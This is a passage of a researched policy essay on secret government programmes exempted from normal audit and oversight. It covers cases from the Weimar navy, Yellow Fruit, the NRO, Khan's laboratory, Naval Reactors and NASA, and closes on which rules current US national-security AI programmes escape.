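Karl Severing, a Social Democrat who became interior minister in June 1928, described the new arrangement as a witness at Nuremberg. In Project Gutenberg's text of the trial, he recalls a cabinet meeting on 18 October 1928 at which the heads of the army and navy explained their breaches of the treaty and promised not to commit any more without the government's knowledge. When he asked how much money was involved, they said 5.5 to 6 million marks in total. That was then about $1.3 to $1.4 million, somewhat less than the CIA article's figure for the year, though the two figures may not cover the same things. Severing thought the sums were trivial and accepted some political responsibility for them.

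Parliament regained much less. Admiral Erich Raeder, who took over the navy that autumn, testified that the government had approved the secret work and hidden it for domestic political reasons, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946). Raeder had a strong motive to say so, because the prosecution accused him of rearming behind the government's back. But the navy had no such motive when it wrote its secret history in 1937, under a regime that admired defiance of the treaty. The history's heading for 1928 to 1933, on the next page of PHDN's text, describes the work as having the government's tacit approval while parliament remained uninformed.

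The tighter control lasted about five years. Schuessler records that after Hitler came to power in 1933, the armed forces stopped working with the body that had inspected their secret spending, apparently the cabinet's commission. The secret budget grew greatly, and only the accounting office still checked it. The head of the navy's budget department received wide powers over the secret budget. Until 1934 the department's head was a Commodore Schuessler, probably the man who later compiled the history.

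### Yellow Fruit

After a failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980, the US Army set up several secret units for covert missions. Colonel James Longhofer took charge of an expanded office for them in early 1981. According to Time's *The Secret Army*, one unit, Yellow Fruit, was to make sure the others kept their secrets.

According to a 1987 press report, *Pentagon Linking Secret Army Unit to Contra Money*, the secret Army unit Yellow Fruit set up a front company in Virginia in 1983 called Business Security International, headed by the unit's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Dale Duncan. It is unclear whether the unit had a written exemption from the Army's accounting rules, but cover can weaken an audit even without one. A company that pretends to have no link with the Army cannot easily send its bills through the Army's ordinary offices, and an auditor with only a receipt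 may struggle to tell a purchase made under cover from one that never happened.

Reporting to Congress had suffered before Yellow Fruit existed. The Pentagon briefed key members, who agreed to give Longhofer's office $90 million. But Time reported that the Pentagon did not tell them $20 million of it would set up another secret unit, the Intelligence Support Activity. The secret units worked under loose guidelines and were hard to control, and one became involved in an unauthorised operation planned for Laos.

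In 1983 two of Yellow Fruit's officers complained that Duncan was using false receipts to cover nearly $90,000 in missing money. The new head of special operations asked Longhofer to investigate. Longhofer was by then the military's liaison with the CIA, but he had previously run the office that Yellow Fruit belonged to. He concluded at first that the accusers could not prove their charges. The complaint might have ended there, but Colonel Jerry King, who commanded the Intelligence Support Activity and regarded Longhofer's people as rivals, sent the accusers to more senior officers and later boasted about it. Duncan sued the Army over its investigations. *Intelligence Officer Sues Army Over Probes* reports his claim that three accusers, not two, took their allegations to the Army's intelligence command and the Justice Department.

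The Pentagon audited the unit and closed it by the end of 1983. An Army court later convicted Duncan of financial improprieties and security violations and sentenced him to seven years in prison. The Army also court-martialled Longhofer on charges of disobeying an order to stay out of his old group's affairs and of failing to investigate Duncan thoroughly. He received two years, later cut to one, according to LittleSis' *James Longhofer*, a page that seems to reproduce a newspaper article. Investigators found no basis for prosecuting a dozen other officers, but several of them resigned.

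The audit did not settle whether members of Yellow Fruit had used a Swiss bank account. In 1987, more than three years after the unit closed, a Pentagon official said that they had and that the account still existed. Someone familiar with the investigation told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that there was no evidence of any such account.

The Pentagon then tightened financial and operational controls on its other secret units and began to move all special operations forces under a new command. Yellow Fruit was only one reason for the new command, which Congress had wanted mainly because of the failure in Iran. General Edward Meyer, who as the Army's chief of staff had helped make the secret units permanent, told Time the lesson was that "whatever kind of operation we conduct needs to have oversight".

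### The National Reconnaissance Office

The National Reconnaissance Office grew out of CORONA, the satellite project that the CIA had run with little paperwork. The United States founded the office in the early 1960s to operate its spy satellites and did not admit that it existed until September 1992. By then the office was spending billions of dollars a year but still worked in a way that had suited one small project.

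The office's budget was secret, and few people outside it had the clearances to examine its contracts. Its satellites came from separate Air Force, CIA and Navy programmes, each with its own managers and accounts. Congress also provided money for satellites long before all the bills arrived, and managers held some of it back in case costs rose.

These reserves built up over many years and nobody kept a reliable total, so the agency's leaders could not tell Congress, the Pentagon or the CIA how much unspent money they had. Lohmann ran short of money while his superiors thought all was well, and the satellite managers had far more than their overseers knew. In both cases each project had its own accounts, but no independent official added them up.

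Congress had a warning in 1994, when senators complained that the National Reconnaissance Office had not made clear the full cost of its new headquarters in Virginia, which came to over $300 million. In 1995 and 1996 congressional overseers and auditors found that the office's unspent reserves ran to billions of dollars. The director of central intelligence and the defense secretary removed the office's director, Jeffrey Harris, and his deputy in February 1996. They had failed as managers, but nobody showed that they had taken any of the money.

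Keith Hall, who took over as acting director, reformed the agency's finances and brought it under a single accounting system. This seems a modest reform for an organisation of that size, which suggests that people had changed the original arrangements little as the work grew. CORONA's founders had good reasons to keep few papers, since they had a handful of people and one urgent task. Their successors kept much of that freedom after those reasons had weakened.

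### The Khan laboratories

Pakistan founded its enrichment laboratory at Kahuta in July 1976, two years after India's first nuclear test. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked in the Dutch enrichment industry, ran the laboratory, which was later renamed Khan Research Laboratories. Khan enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas in fast centrifuges, which raised the share that can fuel a reactor or a bomb.

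Pakistan's government separated A. Q. Khan's laboratory from the country's Atomic Energy Commission and exempted it from the normal audits and security checks. Other countries tried to stop Pakistan from buying the equipment it needed, so Khan bought parts through middlemen and front companies. Pakistan's leaders had approved this secret buying, in effect asking him to build a smuggling network, and they left him to run it.

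From the late 1980s Khan and his suppliers also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The laboratory routinely made unexplained payments and shipments, so they would not have alarmed an official who noticed them. Its security mainly protected it from foreign spies and did little to check what Khan himself sent abroad.

Foreign governments exposed the sales. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship bound for Libya searched and found centrifuge parts made by a company in Malaysia. Libya then gave up its weapons programme and handed over what it had bought. On 31 January 2004 Pakistan dismissed Khan as a presidential adviser. Within days he confessed on television, saying he had acted without the government's permission, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him.

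Khan later withdrew his televised confession and said he had taken the blame for others. How much Pakistan's generals knew remains disputed. No independent inquiry has tested either version, because the pardon spared him a trial and Pakistan refused to let foreign investigators question him directly. The confession served his superiors much as Lohmann's promise to take the blame was meant to serve Gessler, and it is equally weak evidence of what his superiors knew.

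Pakistan's reforms, unusually, began before the public scandal, so the scandal cannot have prompted them. The government set up the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons, in February 2000, almost four years before the ship's discovery, and moved Khan out of the director's job at the laboratory in 2001. The authority's secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, now oversees the laboratory. Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests are a more likely cause of the reforms, because a nuclear-armed state needs a chain of command, though private suspicions about Khan may also have contributed. The scandal probably helped the authority gain power, and an act of parliament gave it a firmer legal basis in 2010.

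Central control did not stop the sales at once. In 2003, parts for Libya were still on their way from a factory in a country where Pakistan's new authority had no power. An exemption that lets someone build a network outside the host institution may therefore do harm even after the host withdraws the exemption.

### How far the habits travelled

The exemptions look alike, but the leaders had agreed to different things.

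| Programme | What leaders had approved | What they lost sight of | How it came out | What the host did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German navy funds, 1923–27 | Breaking the Versailles Treaty | Film loans and failed businesses | A journalist and a former film director | Put a commission in charge of secret spending |
| Yellow Fruit, 1982–83 | Covert work behind a false company | Nearly $90,000 | Members complained, with help from a rival officer | Closed the unit, held trials and tightened controls |
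| National Reconnaissance Office, to 1996 | A secret budget with separate accounts | Billions of dollars in unspent reserves | Congress and auditors | Removed two leaders and unified the accounts |
| Khan's laboratory, 1976–2001 | Secret buying without normal audit | Sales abroad, unless some leaders knew | Foreign governments and Libya | Centralised control, then dismissed and pardoned Khan |

The German case has the best evidence that concealment spread beyond a secret programme, in this case up to the cabinet. Before 1928 the navy hid its rearmament from parliament and partly from the cabinet. Afterwards the cabinet helped hide it from parliament. Ministers rejected Lohmann's bookkeeping, but they could not fully explain the loans without admitting the breaches of the treaty. The scandal might have forced them to report the secret work, but it gave them a stronger reason to conceal it.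 Spillover may still be too strong a word, because army leaders had told ministers in 1926 about the army's own secret programmes, and the cabinet was probably moving towards knowing cooperation with the armed forces anyway.

Yellow Fruit's habits seem to have stayed inside the unit while the Army lost sight of it. The Laos plan and the money that Congress never heard about probably both came from the same loose guidelines, not from bad practice spreading between secret units. The decision not to tell Congress also came before Yellow Fruit existed. Members of Yellow Fruit reported Duncan themselves, so not all of the people closest to him had accepted what he did.

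Loose accounting lasted and grew inside the satellite programme until the programme had become an institution in its own right. There is no good evidence that either of its hosts, the Pentagon and the CIA, copied its accounting practices. Khan's laboratory also looks contained if one considers only other Pakistani institutions, because nobody has shown that they sold nuclear technology too, but the harm from its sales spread to three other countries.

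Leaders most clearly chose to break the rules in Germany, where they wanted the navy to violate the treaty, and in Pakistan, where they wanted Khan to evade export controls. Both governments then found it hard to punish Lohmann and Khan, because full trials would have revealed what they had asked the men to do. The Army had much less to hide about Duncan's receipts, and it prosecuted him. The severity of the punishment is therefore a poor guide to the harm done, and colleagues who saw Lohmann and Khan escape trial may have concluded that they could too.

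### The programmes nobody hears about

These four programmes are known because they failed in ways that outsiders could notice. Phoebus owed money to banks, Duncan's staff complained and a rival officer helped them, and Libya changed its policy. If Phoebus had made a profit, Lohmann might have kept his post for years with the same useless audit.

His better projects stayed hidden even during the scandal. The foreign press missed the treaty breaches, and the American embassy showed little curiosity about his motives. The British and French governments may have preferred not to notice. In testimony reproduced by the Nuremberg Trials Project, Raeder recalled that an Allied inspector leaving Kiel in 1925 told the Germans they had not said a single true word but had lied so cleverly that he was grateful. Raeder was defending himself, and the story made the breaches sound harmless, but it fits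 the lack of interest abroad two years later.

The German commission that supervised secret spending after 1927 may be a rare documented success, since the illegal budget tripled without any known abuse. Historians can study it because Germany lost the next war and the Allies captured its files, which happens to few governments with secret accounts.

If successful secret programmes become public less often than failed ones, outsiders can greatly overestimate the failure rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 secret programmes escape normal audit and 10 of them lose control of their money. If half of those failures become public, but only one in 20 of the sound programmes does, outsiders will know of five failures and four or five successes. They might conclude that about half of such programmes fail, when the true rate is one in ten. Outsiders can also underestimate the number of failures.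 If secrecy hides failures as well as successes, the public record will contain too few of both, and the number of scandals will be a poor guide to the number of lapses.

The four cases are also weak evidence that the exemption caused the losses, because ordinary military projects lose money too, some under full audit. A fair test would use audits to compare secret and open programmes of similar size and difficulty, but most audits of the secret ones are still classified.

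## When has an exempted programme kept or raised standards?

Some exempted programmes have standards at least as strict as the rules they escape. The best-known American example is Naval Reactors, the office in charge of the nuclear reactors that drive the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. The Atomic Energy Act requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for civilian power reactors but not for military ones. The commission and its expert advisers have reviewed new naval designs, but they can only advise. The programme is public, but its designs are classified.

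### How Naval Reactors works

Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, set up the programme in the late 1940s and ran it until early 1982. Its first ship, the submarine USS *Nautilus*, put to sea under nuclear power in 1955.

Naval Reactors is responsible for a reactor from research and design through disposal, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compared NASA with the Navy after the loss of a space shuttle. An official who accepts a doubtful weld to save a month therefore leaves the problem for the same office, and perhaps for the same official ten years later. The fleet runs the ships day to day, within limits that Naval Reactors sets.

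When Rickover left, President Reagan put the arrangement in writing in Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982). The order gives the Navy's unit and the Energy Department's unit a single director, whose appointment the President must approve. The term is eight years, several times longer than most admirals spend in a post, and the two departments' secretaries must both agree to shorten or extend it. Congress later gave the order the force of law. The U.S. Code's *Title 50, §2406* also makes the director a deputy administrator in the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, with direct access to the Energy Secretary. If an admiral wants a ship at sea sooner than the director thinks safe, the director therefore has a superior outside the Navy. The FBI agents who stayed out of harsh interrogations at Guantánamo had a similar advantage, because they answered to their own director.

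The office's representatives at shipyards and laboratories report to headquarters instead of to the managers they watch. The office also controls the selection, training and assignment of the people who run the reactors. Rickover interviewed officer candidates himself, and his successors have continued to do so.

Some of Naval Reactors' stricter habits concerned how people disagreed and justified decisions. The Columbia board found that the programme's leaders encouraged minority opinions and bad news, and expected management to examine an issue critically itself when nobody disagreed. Contractors had to put their technical recommendations in formal, peer-reviewed letters. The programme also recorded the reason for every technical requirement, so an engineer who wanted to relax a limit could look up what it was for. This helps against the slow drift that Vaughan described.

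### What the safety record proves

By the end of 2024 the Navy's nuclear ships had travelled over 177 million miles, and their reactors had run for more than 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), according to Naval Reactors (2025). The programme had 97 reactors in operation. It reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Naval Reactors made the same statement in about 1979, when the total was 1,800 reactor-years, and its operating experience has since grown fourfold.

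Even so, if accidents happen at random and at a steady rate, 7,600 reactor-years without one rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one accident per 2,500 reactor-years. A fleet of 97 reactors could therefore still have an accident about every 26 years.

A comparison with civilian plants is no more decisive. American power stations have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years and have had one severe accident, at Three Mile Island. If naval and civilian reactors were equally safe and there had been one accident between them, it would have happened at a civilian plant about 40% of the time by chance. Naval reactors are also smaller and spend much of their time well below full power. The daily practices of the Navy's staff are better evidence that it is stricter.

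That evidence includes some failures. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine USS *Hampton* had skipped routine checks on the chemistry of the reactor's cooling water and forged the records. In 2014 it disclosed that instructors at a reactor training site in South Carolina had been cheating on a qualification exam, and it expelled more than 30 sailors. Breaking the rules had become normal for the people involved, even though the programme had the strictest reputation in the armed forces. In both cases the Navy discovered the misconduct, punished people and announced what had happened.

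Other critics have focused on Rickover. He had final authority over naval reactors for more than 30 years, and officers who disagreed with him had few ways to appeal. In 1985 the Navy Secretary, John Lehman, censured him for accepting tens of thousands of dollars in gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines for the programme. A regulator outside the Navy might have discovered the gifts sooner, or at least had less reason to overlook them. The programme also compiles its own statistics, and because much of its work is classified, outsiders cannot count its near misses.

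### The loss of the *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry thought a pipe joint in the engine room had most likely failed, letting in water that damaged electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The submarine lacked the power to climb and could not empty its ballast tanks fast enough to surface. The loss doesn't count as a reactor accident, although the reactor's shutdown probably contributed to it.

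Two months later the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme to certify that a submarine can keep water out and recover if some gets in. The Navy restricted how deep a submarine could go and how it could manoeuvre until inspectors had recertified it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced SUBSAFE's methods partly to earlier flooding accidents and partly to ideas that Naval Reactors had introduced. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men, had not been certified.

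The Navy's reactor programme is a fair example of strict practice spreading out of an exempted programme, but only after the submarine *Thresher* sank. For eight years after the *Nautilus* first sailed, the Navy built submarines in which the reactor compartment had to meet one standard and much of the remaining pipework a lower one. Rickover told Congress after the sinking that the fault lay in the general approach to designing, building and inspecting ships, rather than in any single bad joint. Engineers working to the two standards shared the same shipyards, so ignorance of the stricter methods is unlikely to have been the obstacle. Strict methods are slow and expensive, so they probably spread less easily than habits that save time, and other managers had little reason to copy them before the disaster.

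Naval practice also reached civilian power stations through people who changed jobs, with mixed results. All four operators in the control room when the accident at Three Mile Island began had trained in the Navy. Their training in the Navy and at the plant had taught them not to let the reactor's cooling system fill completely with water, which is partly why they cut back the emergency cooling that would have protected the core. After the accident the industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and chose Eugene Wilkinson, the first captain of the *Nautilus*, as its first president.

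### NASA borrows from the Navy

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Over 22 years NASA had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with three organisations that it thought handled high risks well: Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that checks rockets for the Air Force.

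The board stressed that NASA and the Navy differed in who could waive a rule. At NASA the shuttle programme controlled engineering and safety as well as cost and schedule, so the managers under pressure to launch could also relax the requirements. In the Navy a separate technical authority owned the requirements, and a SUBSAFE manager could alter one only with its approval and that of the office that verified compliance. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, said in an interview quoted by Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

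NASA had tried something similar in 1986, when it created a safety office after the presidential commission on the *Challenger* accident asked for an independent one. But the office wasn't independent in practice, because its head lacked direct authority over safety work, and safety staff at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to judge. Congress's auditors pointed this out in 1990, and the *Columbia* board found the problem still there 13 years later.

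Naval Reactors learned more from the *Challenger* accident than NASA did. From 1996 it taught more than 5,000 of its staff about the launch decision in a seminar, and senior NASA managers eventually attended the 143rd session. NASA had no comparable course for new engineers or future managers.

The board gives a failure rate of 2.9% for rocket launches that the Aerospace Corporation helped to verify, against 14.6% for commercial launches. But the Air Force and commercial customers use different rockets and pay different prices, so independent checking may explain only part of the gap.

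NASA (2003) describes an exchange with the Navy that began in August 2002, before the *Columbia* accident, in which NASA staff studied SUBSAFE and then Naval Reactors. After the accident, following the Navy's example became a public recommendation, and Congress called the director of Naval Reactors as a witness on how NASA should reorganise, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. NASA later gave engineers outside the shuttle programme authority over technical requirements. This is good evidence that the Navy's rules spread to NASA, but weaker evidence that the Navy's habits did.

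### High-reliability theory and Sagan's objections

In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. According to their work, which became known as high-reliability theory, good design and management can make up for ordinary human error well enough for an organisation to avoid most disasters for a long time. Leaders have to put safety first, and the organisation needs backups for people as well as machines. Staff train constantly, learn from small mistakes, and share a culture strong enough that a junior person can be trusted to act alone in an emergency.

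The sociologist Charles Perrow took the opposing view in his normal accident theory. He thought serious accidents were bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and where trouble spreads too fast to stop.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) on the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion and so seemed to support high reliability theory. He found many near accidents in the records. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signalled pilots to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An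 officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

Sagan objected to nearly every part of the theory. Backups can add danger, as the alarm did, because they make a system more complicated and can lead people to take more risks or leave the checking to somebody else. Leaders care about safety, but they also care about budgets, readiness and their own reputations. A strong military culture may teach people to protect the unit from outsiders. Units also learn less from mistakes than the theory predicts, because people who fear blame do not report their mistakes and secrecy stops units from seeing each other's reports.

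The last two objections apply directly to Naval Reactors, a close-knit and partly secret organisation that picks its own members. Its rule about bad news partly answers them, and it publicised the 2014 cheating, which shows that it can admit some faults. But the nuclear arsenal also had a clean record, and outsiders learned how often luck had helped only when they gained access to the files. No outsider has made a similar study of the Navy's reactors. High-reliability researchers also chose organisations for their good records, as the Columbia board did, so they could easily have missed others that had the same virtues and failed.

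The board used both theories. It thought high-reliability theory described the culture NASA needed well, and it took from Perrow the warning that extra layers of protection can create new ways to fail.

### A consent rule that few people could read

In August 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted 15 Nazi doctors and officials of atrocities and set out ten principles for experiments on people, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first is that the subject's voluntary consent is essential. Most American doctors thought the code was meant for criminals and had little to do with their own work.

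Moreno (1997), in *Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics*, shows that the code carried more weight in secret Pentagon meetings. Military planners wanted to know how much radiation troops could stand, and some proposed testing prisoners who volunteered. In 1950 Shields Warren, the head of biology and medicine at the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that the United States had only recently finished "trying Germans for doing exactly the same thing". Two years later a Pentagon lawyer, Stephen Jackson, advised adopting the whole code because it already had international legal standing.

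On 26 February 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson signed a memorandum that set rules for human experiments in research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. It required written consent, banned experiments on prisoners of war, and required a service secretary to approve each experiment in writing. On paper, a secret part of the government had a stricter rule than most open hospitals.

The memorandum was classified Top Secret, as papers about these weapons usually were. The Department of Defense's *DOD Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records 1944-1994* records that it went to the three service secretaries, with copies for the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon's Research and Development Board. The next day an official at the board asked to copy it for five committees that dealt with such research, but the Defense Secretary's office refused.

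The services then differed in how widely they circulated the policy. In the Air Force it reached six senior offices by 10 March, and there is no sign that it went further. Investigators found no evidence that it got below the Secretary of the Navy, though the Navy already required the Secretary's approval for experiments on its personnel. Staff of the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which worked on atomic weapons, knew by November that a policy existed, but nobody seems to have sent it to them formally.

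The Army did much better. A biochemist in its chemical warfare branch had seen the rules by May, and the Secretary of the Army asked for a review of their classification. In June the Army issued them as an unclassified directive, according to the 1995 *ACHRE Report* by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed to investigate government radiation research. The committee could not say how many researchers had learned of the rules, and had difficulty explaining why some atomic test experiments had followed parts of them while others had not.

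Secrecy cannot explain all of this, since the Army's version of the rules was open within four months. In August 1953 the Army sent seven chemical warfare projects for approval but left out Operation TOP HAT, which used Chemical Corps troops to test ways of cleaning off mustard gas, nerve gas and germ warfare agents. The National Academies' *Veterans at Risk* (1993), which summarises the Army's later review, reports that the troops had not volunteered and were not informed. The Army had labelled the operation a field exercise. The rules did not describe in detail which experiments needed approval, and the Army's reviewers later called this a loophole.

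The Atomic Energy Commission failed in a similar way. It set out consent requirements in two letters in 1947, but the advisory committee found no evidence that the Commission wrote them into contracts or routinely told its researchers about them. In 1951 an official at its Los Alamos laboratory had to ask what the policy was.

The commission's rules on radiation risk worked much better. Hospitals and universities that wanted radioisotopes (radioactive forms of elements, used to trace processes in the body) had to set up a local committee to review each proposed use, which a commission committee then reviewed again. The commission advertised the programme widely and trained people to handle the materials. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that institutions had widely adopted these reviews, though it could not tell whether they always followed them. No such system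 existed for radiation from sources outside the body, such as X-ray machines, whose supply the commission did not control. Doctors may also have accepted the reviews more easily because they limited physical danger and did not require asking patients for permission.

Wilson's memorandum did not apply to the CIA, whose director approved MKULTRA less than two months after it was issued. The agency did not formally adopt consent rules until 1976, the year after the Pentagon declassified the memorandum. A presidential memorandum (Federal Register, 1997) later barred researchers on classified projects from waiving informed consent.

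### What separates these cases

Four features seem to matter: who can waive a rule, how long leaders stay, whether the programme bears the consequences of its own failures, and whether others may read its rules.

| | Who could waive a rule | Who would notice a failure | Who could learn the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | Its own engineers, independent of the fleet | The crew and the Navy | Other agencies, though designs are secret |
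| SUBSAFE | A technical authority, with a second office checking | The crew and the Navy | Other agencies |
| NASA's shuttle before 2003 | The managers responsible for the launch schedule | Everyone, but only after a disaster | Anyone |
| The 1953 consent rule | Unclear, since officials could decide that it did not apply | The subjects, if they knew of the experiment | At first, a few senior offices |

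The shuttle is the most useful comparison, because NASA's rules were open and its disasters were televised. Its standards still slipped, which suggests that openness and visible consequences are not enough when the people who want to launch can also waive the rules. An organisation also learns little from disasters that come 17 years apart. Naval Reactors learns more often, from inspections and from running nearly a hundred reactors at once.

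Stable leadership is more ambiguous, because an eight-year term that protects a careful director from impatient admirals would also protect a careless one. Khan's 25 years in charge of his laboratory gave him time to build a smuggling network. A long term probably helps only when someone else can check the director's work, and critics of Naval Reactors trust that checking less than any other part of the programme.

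Naval Reactors has all these features at once, so its record cannot show which of them matters most. The Navy kept its reactor designs secret and still taught its safety methods to thousands of people, including NASA's managers. The consent rule gives clearer evidence on sharing. Wilson's memorandum, which set out the rule, contained no weapons data, though it would have revealed that the Pentagon was considering experiments on people. The Army quickly released an open version, which suggests that the secrecy was unnecessary.

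## Which rules do AI programmes escape today?

The Pentagon's 1953 consent rule was strict, but officials at first kept it from most of the researchers it bound. By contrast, the main American rulebook on AI today is public but excludes classified systems. The documents meant to govern those systems are advisory, unfinished or secret. The European Union's AI law also excludes military systems. In both places, a company can use a new model on its own computers with little outside supervision.

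### National security systems

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the rules for AI in federal agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, and stop using it if it doesn't meet minimum standards. AI is high-impact when its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but must explain why in writing, tell OMB within 30 days and normally publish a summary.

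OMB's rules do not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Federal law uses that term for systems that handle classified information or serve intelligence work, weapons or the command of troops. The exclusion therefore covers some unclassified software, such as a missile's guidance program, but not routine administration. The rules would apply if the Army used a language model to screen job applicants, but not if it used the same model to help choose targets.

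Intelligence agencies have a wider exemption. OMB only encourages them to follow the minimum practices, even for high-impact AI outside national security systems. Neither the intelligence agencies nor the Pentagon has to compile the yearly inventory of AI uses that other agencies send to OMB and publish. At civilian agencies, most basic and applied research falls outside the rules, and small pilots can skip the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them and keeps a central record.

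A footnote in OMB's memo lists the documents that should govern national security systems instead: the Pentagon's 2022 plan for "responsible AI", the intelligence agencies' ethics principles, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported on how the Pentagon was carrying out the 2022 plan. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the plan to ethical principles from 2020 and a 2021 memo with six "tenets" on matters such as oversight and testing. The plan turned these into 64 tasks.

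The Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 by April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its 10 posts. A council meant to settle shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department told the auditors that they had run into difficulties in the meantime that more collaboration could have eased.

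The auditors also surveyed officials on 10 AI projects, out of 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had counted by February. Most of the projects had taken at least first steps towards the tenets. But four officials said the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. It may matter more that the tenets are a memo and have never been a department instruction, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, points out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Because the tenets are not binding, a programme hardly needs an exemption from them.

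The government has done better in cybersecurity. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets requirements for national security systems that are at least as strict as those for other federal systems. Under the memorandum, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can issue emergency directives across the government and regularly assesses agencies' security, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. Secret programmes can evidently have parallel rules backed by inspections, but the government has so far mostly just promised these for the risks of AI itself.

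### What replaced the 2024 memorandum

President Biden tried to fill the gap in October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25. A companion framework prohibited some uses, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required agencies to test high-impact systems and keep track of waivers.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", presumably including the framework. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors.

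NSPM-11 still requires agencies to test AI and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties, but it leaves most of the detail to later documents. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, had until 3 September to issue a policy for AI in national security systems that matched OMB's civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". A classified annex was due by the same date, and standard testing methods were due a month later. It is unclear whether officials met these deadlines. Even if the annex exists, outsiders cannot read it, so they cannot tell whether it tightens the public text or makes exceptions to it.

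Analysts disagree about whether NSPM-11 loosened or tightened the rules on AI. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC accuses the memorandum's drafters of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the memorandum and an executive order signed three days earlier as signs of a more careful approach than the administration had taken in 2025. Both views are defensible, because NSPM-11 keeps general duties of testing and accountability but removes a specific public list of things agencies may not do. The list was probably more useful for oversight, because an inspector can more easily check whether an agency has broken a specific prohibition than whether it has followed a general principle.

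The most tightly limited exemption in NSPM-11 concerns suppliers. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for at most a year, and must personally report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The published text has no similar time limit or reporting duty for an AI system that skips a test.

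### The Pentagon's strategy and its testers

Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 memo calling for an "AI-first" force changed what the Pentagon means by responsible AI. According to GAO, it directs the department to use models free from company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and it sets faster timelines for development. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board inside the department that can waive requirements no statute imposes, which include most of the Pentagon's own testing and certification rules. Legal review of weapons and the tests that Congress requires are harder to remove.

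Those tests depend on an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose head also chooses which secret weapons programmes to oversee. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing has since partly recovered, but GAO warned that the office would struggle to oversee testing effectively if the limits on its staff continued. A secret programme could therefore follow every rule and still get very little scrutiny.

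Some of the Pentagon's rules have become stricter. An instruction in force since September 2026 requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical software, and requires developers to record which models they used. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes exemptions and extra handling requirements for certain classified and intelligence work. These seem to concern the sharing of code.

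### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. ETO AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text as *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve some weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this senior review for urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

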